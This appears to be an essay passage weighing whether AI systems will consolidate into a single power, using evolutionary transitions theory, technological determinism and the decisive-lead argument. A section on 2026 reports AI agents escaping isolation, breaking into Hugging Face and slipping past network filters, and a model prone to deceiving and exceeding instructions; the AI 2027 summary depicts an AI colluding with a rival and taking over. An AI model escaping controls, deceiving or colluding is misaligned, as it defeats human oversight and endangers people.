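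John Maynard Smith, the biologist who reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe*, set out the theory with Eörs Szathmáry in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They wanted to explain how units that had competed came to cooperate so closely. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells into complex ones, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. Their list also included new ways to store and pass on information, such as the genetic code and human language. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) considered only the transitions that produced a new individual. They required that the members can reproduce only as part of the group, and that they have so little conflict that the group behaves like a single organism.

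### From cells to animals and from insects to colonies

Animals evolved from single-celled organisms whose daughter cells began to stay attached after division. One advantage was that clumps are harder to eat. *The Evolution of Multicellularity* (Grosberg and Strathmann, 2007) describes an experiment in which a single-celled alga evolved into stable colonies within 100 generations of living with a predator. The predator could hardly eat the colonies, and they remained colonies after the experimenters removed the predator.

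Cells in a group can specialise. In some relatives of the alga *Volvox*, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their tails to keep the colony afloat. A small cell that stopped swimming and started dividing, which biologists call a cheat, would leave more descendants for a while, but the colony would sink if many did so.

Animals limit cheating by starting life as a single cell, usually a fertilised egg. Their cells are therefore almost genetically identical, so a muscle cell that leaves no descendants still helps the eggs or sperm to pass on its genes. A mutant cell may multiply at the body's expense, as in cancer, but it normally dies with the body. If the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it, so the cheats have no cooperators to exploit.

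Slime moulds form groups in a riskier way, with separate cells crawling together when food runs out. In many species, some of the cells die building a stalk that lifts the others, which become spores. Cells from different families may join, and a cheating family can take more than its share of the spores. According to West and colleagues, species that form groups by gathering have never become permanently multicellular.

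Insect colonies began when young insects stayed in the nest and helped their mother instead of breeding. Under a form of Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, helping spreads an insect's genes if

(relatedness to siblings) × (extra siblings raised) > (relatedness to own young) × (own young given up).

An insect whose mother has only one mate is on average as closely related to its siblings as to its own young, by one-half in each case. It therefore passes on more of its genes if it gives up 10 young to add 11 siblings. If every sibling has a different father, relatedness between siblings falls to one-quarter, and the helper must add more than 20. West and colleagues report that insects completed this transition only where offspring stayed to help parents who mated for life. Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but this began only after workers had lost the ability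 to found colonies. Workers can still lay eggs that would become males, but other workers eat most of them, which suppresses the remaining conflict.

### From biology to a single AI

The argument that AI systems will likewise merge into one has four premises:

1. Evolution has a general direction, in which independent units merge into larger individuals.
2. They merge because cooperating groups outcompete isolated units, and this holds at every scale.
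3. AI systems are subject to the same process.
4. The process continues until one individual includes everything.

If all four are true, AI systems will eventually merge into one.

John Stewart, a writer on evolution, comes closest to making this argument. He argued in a paper that the trends towards diversity and integration are "likely to culminate in the emergence of a global entity", according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Does Evolution Have a Direction?* (2014). In *The Evolutionary Manifesto* (2008), he had earlier argued that cooperative teams can do better than isolated individuals at every level of organisation. He expected this advantage to drive life towards larger cooperative groups wherever it arises, whether the improvements come from genes, culture or deliberate planning.

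Stewart forecasts one organisation that contains many AI systems. He expects a global society to manage AI along with the planet's other resources, and wants it to restrict how people develop AI. To forecast a single AI, one would also have to claim that the AI systems inside this society would merge. Other writers on a global superorganism also start from human society. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a debate about whether human society is, or may become, an individual that dominates its members as an organism dominates its cells.

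### Whether evolution has a general direction

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and that the evidence does not show that they do. Bacteria, for example, are probably no more complex than their ancestors of two billion years ago. Twenty years later, in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) still said only that certain lineages had become more complex. These claims are consistent with Popper's view that there is no law of evolution.

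Szathmáry suggested comparing the record with what chance alone would produce. Suppose 16 lineages start at level 0, the lowest possible level of complexity. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level. The rest move down one, or stay put if they are at level 0. After four steps the average has risen to about 1.2 and one lineage has reached level 4, but six are at level 0. The average rises only because no lineage can fall below level 0.

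Simpler forms of life also survive a transition. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that more complex organisms come to live alongside simpler ones rather than replacing them. In an article for Integral World, Stewart himself limits the trend to "some living processes". This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it leaves open whether AI systems would be among those processes.

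Some transitions have happened often and others very rarely. Grosberg and Strathmann count at least 25 origins of multicellular life. *The origins of multicellular organisms* gives about ten origins among complex cells, using a stricter definition that requires lasting connections and communication between cells. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) discuss the rarer cases in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

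| Transition | Known independent origins |
|---|---|
| Simple multicellular life | At least 25, or about 10 by the stricter definition |
| Large, complex bodies | 3 (plants, animals and fungi), or at least 5 if red and brown algae count separately |
| Photosynthetic bacteria becoming parts of a complex cell | 2 |
| Complex cells, formed when one microbe came to live inside another | 1 with living descendants |

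The table lists only transitions that happened. Many lineages of bacteria and other single-celled organisms have lived for billions of years without making any of them, and a few lineages have reversed one. One cancer of dogs, for example, descends from the cells of a single animal and now spreads from dog to dog as a parasite. The record shows that merging is possible and sometimes common, but not that a particular set of units will merge.

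### Whether the transitions would happen again

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that the history of life depended heavily on accidents. In 1989 he wrote that if that history were rewound and run again, evolution would take "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology*). Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argued that evolution would reach many of the same results, because unrelated lineages have repeatedly evolved the same solutions.

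In 2006 Geerat Vermeij tested whether innovations that seem unique were really improbable. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations that biologists thought had arisen only once, including the genetic code and feathers, with 55 that had arisen repeatedly. Live Science reports that most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. It also reports that human language was a conspicuous exception among the unique innovations.

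Vermeij proposed that time had destroyed the evidence of other origins. According to Mills and colleagues, he found that among groups that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently, 50 to 75 per cent of those with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. Groups this small can easily die out and leave no trace. The first groups to evolve an innovation can also prevent others from evolving it later. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that bacteria evolved two ways of living on light, which together prevented a third from evolving.

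Vermeij's survey shows that an event that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily unlikely, but it doesn't show that the event was likely, because an improbable innovation could also be old and unique. Experiments suggest that the likelihood of evolving a trait again varies from trait to trait. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains that natural selection can lead separate populations to the same few good solutions, while rare events and the order of mutations can make them diverge. Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from one ancestor, since 1988. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,000 generations.

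Neither side of this dispute lends much support to a forecast of one AI. If Gould was right, nobody can count on another transition. If Conway Morris and Vermeij were right, merging may well happen again, but the innovations they thought most repeatable are ones that many separate lineages acquired.

### Groups that cooperate without merging

Cooperation is common in nature, and most cooperative groups never become individuals. West and colleagues apply their two conditions to several well-known cases.

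| Group | Members can reproduce only in the group | Very little internal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

The benefits of cooperation are therefore not enough for a merger. Stewart knows this, and argues that groups also need something more powerful than any member to enforce rules against taking the benefits without contributing. But he treats the steps from cells to animals, beehives, tribes and nations as all of the same kind. By West and colleagues' conditions, the steps before tribes produce true individuals, while tribes and nations are looser groups. Szathmáry does list human societies with language as a major transition, partly because language is a new way to pass on information. This is a good reason to call language important, but a nation can have language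 without meeting West and colleagues' conditions for an individual.

### Whether AI systems could take part

Current AI systems do not reproduce in the way the theory requires. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) writes that developers repeatedly retrain and update large language models, so the models change and persist without having offspring. He asks how humans and AI might still become one evolutionary individual. He had raised the question with Michael Hochberg in an article that the Santa Fe Institute summarises in *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

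Rainey considers three routes. A powerful AI system, perhaps a centralised one, might coordinate human affairs for generations without reproducing. AI systems might instead copy themselves, vary and compete, and some could form partnerships with humans in which each came to depend on the other. Or children might inherit AI systems based on those their parents had used, so that human and AI lineages continued together.

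Only the second and third routes could produce a new individual, because in these the human-AI pair itself would reproduce and natural selection could favour some pairs over others. A centralised AI, the route most similar to a singleton, has the least biological support. It might change which humans did well, but Rainey places it largely outside the theory unless the combination of humans and AI also reproduced.

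Businesses may be a more likely starting point than families. If a company's knowledge, training and routines were all stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system, hire new staff and found a similar company. These companies would compete, and those that produced the most successful copies would spread. Schönfeldt explores the same possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Rainey warns that humans could lose much of their independence in such a company, as bacteria did when they became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Even then, the result would be many competing companies rather than a single power.

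None of this is a forecast that a merger must happen. According to a press release that the science news service idw published on the 2025 article, the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

### Why a transition ends with many individuals

Every known biological transition has produced a population of competing individuals. Cells joined to form animals, and animals eat each other. Insects joined to form colonies, and neighbouring ant colonies fight over food and territory. This competition helped produce cooperation inside each group, since colonies with less internal conflict left more descendant colonies.

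Even the Argentine ant has rival supercolonies. One stretches for about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe, and ants from opposite ends accept each other as nestmates, but they fight ants from another supercolony in Catalonia. Szathmáry classes ant supercolonies as "limited transitions", which have not led to a wide range of new species.

All known life descends from one ancestral species or population, whose competitors left no living descendants. That lineage has since split into millions of species that compete for food, light and space. A lineage that eliminates every rival can therefore produce new rivals from its own branches, and copies of a victorious AI might also diverge unless something kept them alike.

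### Gaia and the missing rivals

Biologists have already debated whether natural selection could produce an individual the size of a planet. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things together keep the Earth's chemistry, and possibly its climate, suitable for life. Lovelock compared the Earth to an organism. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, quote Richard Dawkins's 1982 objection that for natural selection to produce such a system would require "a set of rival Gaias, presumably on different planets". Badly regulated planets would have to die, and successful ones would have to spread copies of their life to new planets.

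W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that species that cheated would win long before the planet suffered for it. A species that stopped contributing to the common good might gain at once, while the damage might take thousands or millions of years to appear.

A calculation shows the effect of having rival groups. Suppose each member of a group leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in the group, and cheats leave 0.2 more because they avoid the effort of cooperating. Of two groups of 100, one starts with 80 cooperators and the other with 20.

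| | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 79% |
| Second group | 20% | 18% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 56% |
| One group of 200, with no rival | 50% | 48% |

Cheats become more common within both groups, but cooperators become more common overall because the more cooperative group grows faster. Cooperators keep this advantage only if the population keeps forming groups that differ from each other. When there is only one group, nothing offsets the success of the cheats.

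By 2019 Doolittle had changed his mind. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, he argues that the ancestor of all present life did have rivals on the early Earth, and that selection can act on how long lineages last as well as on how fast they multiply. A lineage that acquires a feature that helps it survive has more time to acquire another, so the surviving lineages will tend to have several such features, possibly including cooperation between species.

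This is a reasonable answer to Dawkins, but it gives little support to the forecast of a single AI. Doolittle's account still requires rival lineages for the survivor to outlast. The survivor includes both lions and antelopes, and no agency makes decisions for all of them, so it is not a singleton. Meynell and Lopez defend Gaia differently, by arguing that the Earth can be an organism without belonging to a population that evolves by natural selection. If they are right, a planet-wide individual is possible, but the earlier transitions give no reason to expect one, because they produced individuals that did belong to such populations.

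Stewart accepts much of the objection. He writes that an entity spanning a planet "has no immediate competitors", so natural selection will not give it the ability to act as a whole. People would have to develop that ability deliberately. He expects the prospect of peace and prosperity, and crises such as global warming, to help create a global society. But he thinks its later development depends on enough people adopting the advance of evolution as their own goal. If they do not, he writes, evolution on Earth will stall and humanity will be "a failed evolutionary experiment".

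The reply is consistent, but it makes the forecast conditional on what people choose. Natural selection would not carry out the last step, so its past success is weak evidence about whether that step will happen. Stewart also describes life as moving "inexorably" towards global unity, which is hard to reconcile with his warning that it may fail. His appeal to readers to help evolution along resembles the moral law that Popper found in Marxism, except that Stewart does not think the outcome is guaranteed.

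### When merging is favoured

Developers can combine AI systems without natural selection. One company could buy its rivals, or design a single system to do the work of many. The objections to the biological argument therefore do not show that many AI systems will survive. The theory is more useful for identifying conditions that make a merger more likely.

One condition is that specialising increases total output. Suppose two AI systems each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks, and effort *x* on a task yields *x*². Their total output is 1 if both split their effort equally and 2 if each takes one task. If effort yields √*x* instead, splitting it equally gives about 2.8 and specialising still gives 2. West and colleagues expect division of labour when returns accelerate, as in the first case. But this condition is not enough, because specialists can trade and remain separate, as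 companies do.

The members must also succeed or fail together. Copies of one AI model share their parameters much as an animal's cells share genes, but this does not by itself give them the same goals. If one copy bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, they are on opposite sides. The copies' interests would be closer if a developer kept or deleted whole teams of them according to how well each team performed. The developer would also need to detect members that improved their own results in ways that harmed the team. Honeybee workers police each other in a similar way, by eating eggs that other workers lay.

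If the members also lost the ability to work outside the team, the team would nearly meet West and colleagues' two conditions. This could happen within one company while its competitors built teams of their own. Systems from different companies would have much less reason to merge as long as each company kept its own system running however the others did.

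## The claim that technology follows one fixed course

Whether AI systems merge depends partly on what developers decide to build. Some writers think developers have little to decide, because physics and economics determine which technologies people will have. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the course of civilisation has, to a first approximation, "already been fixed". They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they expect full automation, in which machines do virtually every job. They do not forecast that one company, government or AI system will own the machines. But forecasts of a single power often start from the same assumption that a certain technology is inevitable.

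### The evidence for a fixed course

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. Inventions depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and together they form what players of strategy games call a tech tree. The essay offers two kinds of evidence that people discover this tree rather than design it.

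Simultaneous invention is used as evidence that technology follows a fixed course. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

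The other is the similarity of civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

They also argue that governments cannot suppress a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, but nothing can replace nuclear weapons. They do not count human cloning as an exception, because its benefits would take decades to appear. AI that replaces workers would bring benefits quickly. A person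 with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one present.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Suppose ten teams each have a 20 per cent chance of making an invention within five years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent,

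and if one team gives up, it falls only to 87 per cent. But Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry and could use the same new electrical generators. Their case shows that people with the same knowledge often take the same next step. It cannot show that people who began with different knowledge would end up in the same place. Only the comparison between civilisations bears on that, and it includes far fewer independent cases.

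### Wheels, false alarms and coordination

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) named this view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago's main counterexample is the Aztecs. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow needs none. Carts became common in Mexico only after the Spanish brought them. This shows that a useful technology spreads once somebody has it, which is a more plausible claim than that every society would invent it.

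Drago also calls the theory unfalsifiable, since its defenders can dismiss any technology that people have not developed as unimportant or not yet due. This is only partly fair. They set cloning aside because it pays off slowly, and that claim can be checked without knowing whether anyone has cloned a person. However, the forecast of full automation has no date, so it cannot be proved wrong in any particular year, and the same is true of undated forecasts of a world state.

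Renewable energy is a better example of steering. Governments subsidised wind and solar power before either could compete with fossil fuels, and now both can. Drago thinks developers could similarly prioritise AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, and should do so while ordinary people still earn enough to be important customers. If that is right, the order in which technologies arrive can have lasting effects. Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, but their examples of simultaneous invention concern single steps and provide little evidence about the order of a long series.

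The writer Ilija Lichkovski doubts that different histories would converge. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and a nuclear war might have followed. Lichkovski also points out that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was poorly suited to a script with thousands of characters, so the invention had much smaller effects there. *Human agency at stake*, a reply to Lichkovski, objects that his argument gives too much weight to the will and wisdom of a few powerful people. It accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

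Petrov's decision shows that a catastrophe could have stopped technological development, but not that a surviving civilisation would end up with different technologies. Societies may learn to smelt aluminium whatever path they take, while small accidents determine who learns first and how they use it.

The AI researcher Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay ignores the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting together. A civilisation that could form and carry out intentions could choose which technologies to develop, and Kulveit sees a trend in that direction. Popper's usual question about what sustains a trend applies here, and coordination would have to improve before full automation arrived. Still, the possibility alone counts against the word "inevitable".

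The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this as inconsistent as Marx writing a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he thought certain, and argues that people who really believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. Plekhanov had already answered that objection. The answer is even simpler here, because Barnett and colleagues say that only the outcome is fixed, not its timing. They therefore need a separate argument that sooner is better, and they argue that automation would bring great wealth and medical cures for people alive today.

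### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The belief that technology is heading for a fixed destination is more than a century old. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "law of acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal output. Adams later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

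To get his dates, Adams assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, or 300 years, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the next two would last 20 years and about 4½, which gives 2025. The answer also depends on whether one counts in years or months, and a law of nature cannot depend on that. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would have cut the electrical phase from 17 years to 60 months, or 5 years.

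The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form, the *Singularity*, a point at which machines more intelligent than people make change too fast for people to follow. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge argued in 1983 that the Singularity was more certain than the process leading to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". In a 1993 lecture, he attributed it to accelerating progress, self-improving machines, and competition so intense that people would do anything to be first. Maisonneuve (2010) quotes his forecast in that lecture that the technology would arrive "within thirty years". When that period ended in 2023, no machine surpassed people at most intellectual work, but AI was improving so quickly that Vinge may have been only somewhat early.

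The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to turn the forecast into a law. He accepts that each technology improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. But he argues that a new technology with a steeper curve takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential. Fisher and Severini report that he extends this "law of accelerating returns" back to the Big Bang and forward to a Singularity in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence will spread through the universe. He has called the Singularity our "destiny".

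Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole process is itself one S-curve. The two views are hard to tell apart from early data. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every decade reaches 32 after five decades, while an S-curve with the same starting value and initial growth rate but a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31. After fifteen decades, the doubling quantity is at 32,768 and the S-curve is at 970. Modis has had trouble predicting ceilings too. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and rising.

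Kurzweil's law also requires a successor to be ready whenever a technology reaches its limits. Popper's growth-of-knowledge argument implies that nobody can predict what the successors will be. Kurzweil could still be right about the total pace, as Moore was about chips, if whatever sustains the pace continues. One study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to double in that time just to keep ideas coming at a constant rate. AI might supply that effort, but the forecast would then depend on what AI can do in research, and a curve that begins at the Big Bang would give it no further support.

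### Prediction, prophecy and self-fulfilling belief

The economist Graeme Snooks has accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. The philosopher Mark Silcox, in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, places the Singularity between prophecy and what Popper called technological prediction, which tells people what they must do to get a result, such as building a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. Silcox sees the Singularity as partly a product of human ingenuity, like the shelter, but he thinks it also marks a permanent limit on what human reason can grasp.

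This border helps sort forecasts about AI. An engineer can estimate what a larger computer will make possible, and others can check the estimate by building it. A forecast that superintelligent machines will then unite, or divide the world among themselves, concerns decisions by agents whose reasoning the forecaster, by assumption, cannot follow. Silcox concludes from novels by Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling that people need to be even more sceptical than Popper was about their ability to understand their own history. Fiction can show how hard such a world is to imagine, but it is not evidence of which outcome is likely.

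Fisher and Severini divide people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which thinks this inevitable, and a weak camp, which thinks it likely. They suspect that the weak camp often borrows from the strong one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, but about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run. Many of them may have absorbed the older forecasts. This is a reason to give the surveys less weight, but the respondents may also have had good reasons for their views.

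The same paper argues that believing in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at many kinds of task, helps to bring it about. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable want to be first, so they invest heavily. If it becomes inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is Popper's Oedipus effect. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is inevitable. A company that gives AGI a 50 per cent chance, and expects to gain 100 billion dollars if it succeeds, has good reason to spend 10 billion. Persuading developers that AGI is merely likely would therefore do little to slow them down.

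### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) offers a more careful version of the idea that technology's destination is fixed. Its *technological completion conjecture* holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A capability is broader than a particular invention. For example, people can send a message across an ocean by cable, radio or satellite, and the conjecture requires only that they find some way to do it.

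If the conjecture is right, neglecting a line of research would only delay its results. Either people would reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding would make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort was enough. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour but who will certainly have arrived after five. The conjecture is compatible with a history in which the Industrial Revolution happened elsewhere, or in which it never happened and inventions came slowly.

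The conjecture avoids much of the growth-of-knowledge argument because a forecaster does not have to predict the discoveries along the way. The forecaster only needs to know what the laws of physics permit, which engineers can sometimes calculate or simulate long before anyone can build the technology. The evidence that human-level intelligence is possible is stronger, since human brains show that matter can produce it.

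Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though research continued. The Mechanize essay denies the second possibility for technologies with large and quick advantages. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and a catastrophe or a deliberate halt could end it.

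Even if the conjecture is true, we can infer little from it about who will rule. "Every important capability" includes weapons and defences against them, and surveillance and the encryption that defeats it. Bostrom writes that the results may depend on the order in which these arrive, on laws and customs, on choices and on chance, and that having a capability does not mean using it. For example, many powers could survive a new weapon if a cheap defence arrived first, but only one might be left if the defence came ten years after the weapon.

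### How many will hold it

Predicting that a technology will arrive is therefore not enough to predict that it will end in a single power. Simultaneous invention is the best evidence that the technology will arrive, but it also suggests that several parties will have it. The table extends the example of independent teams, each with a 20 per cent chance of success in five years.

| Teams | At least one succeeds | At least two succeed |
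|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A single team would have no rivals if it succeeded, but it would probably fail, whereas with thirty teams, more than one will almost certainly succeed. This calculation assumes that the first team to succeed does not stop the others, and a forecaster who expects a single holder has to explain how it would stop them.

The inventions in the Mechanize essay show some of the ways this can happen. Bell's patents kept rivals out of the American telephone business until the patents expired in the 1890s and thousands of competing companies opened. Hall's company was the only American producer of new aluminium until the Second World War, while European firms used Héroult's process. Neither company was anything like a singleton, since both depended on a government to enforce their patents. Military technology had no such authority,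 and monopolies were short or absent. Britain and Germany both had jet fighters in service by 1944, and the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

The Mechanize argument also depends on there being competing powers, since restraint is said to fail because someone else will go ahead and gain the advantage. A singleton would have no such competitor and could forgo a technology for as long as it liked. Anyone who uses the argument to predict that AI will lead to a singleton therefore has to accept that it no longer applies once the singleton exists, and that the course of technology would then depend on what the singleton wanted.

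### Pauses and pacing in 2026

In 2026 AI developers gave some evidence about how far people can alter technology's course. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the company's models escaped isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must halt a training run unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

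Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the new controls were not enough. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

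OpenAI also cancelled a product. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026) approved of the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

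Others asked for delay by agreement. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI has since defined pacing as joint action by developers, combined with government measures, so that safety keeps up with capability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

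These decisions show that people have some control over timing. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, and a successor to the cancelled model appeared within two months. Barnett and colleagues had already granted that delay was possible, so none of this refutes them, but it does not support them much either. They argued that one generation without human clones is little evidence about whether people can forgo a powerful technology, and a few months in which developers carried on are weaker evidence still.

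The clearest proposal to change where AI development leads came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, although Altman had in 2021 called the future that technology would bring "unstoppable". They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and said that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Such a limit would test the Mechanize thesis far better than a pause, but only if every leading developer kept to it for years after breaking it had become profitable.

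## The argument from a decisive technological lead

Some forecasters expect that the first AI developer to automate its own research will pull ahead too fast for the others to catch up, and so will shut them out. This is the strongest argument for AI consolidation because it relies on a mechanism that people can measure now instead of on past historical trends.

### From a head start to permanent control

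The argument has five steps:

1. AI speeds up research on AI.
2. The developer with the best AI gets the biggest speed-up, so a small lead grows.
3. The lead becomes a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
4. The leader uses this advantage to stop rivals from catching up.
5. The leader makes its position permanent.

The mathematician I. J. Good described the first step in 1965, and Bostrom developed most of the others in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI supplies most of that effort, every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. If the difficulty rises more slowly than the effort, progress accelerates. Hilferding's cartels spread by a similar feedback, since each cartel gave its customers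 a reason to form their own.

Bostrom thought the number of winners would depend on how long an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, two teams are unlikely to make the transition at the same time, and the first will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it takes decades, several teams will probably advance together. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

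A leader may also have a great advantage and not use it. The United States, for example, did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom suggested that human leaders hold back in such cases because they are unsure of winning and do not want total control enough to risk so much for it. An AI might not have either of these reasons to hold back.

Even if every step is likely, the whole sequence may not be. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

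### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a story with dates. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its competitors by 3 to 9 months and uses its AI to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by about the end of that year.

The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing an AI whose goals it has failed to control. This AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and their joint successor kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops to build an AI it can control, and the world ends up under a federal government that the United States dominates. Both endings lead to something like a singleton. But in both, the leading AI bargains with the Chinese one instead of defeating it, so a lead of some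 months does not let the leader ignore its rival.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not present any of this as inevitable. They called the scenario "one of many possible futures", and later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed story is useful even if it is improbable.

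They have also kept checking the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

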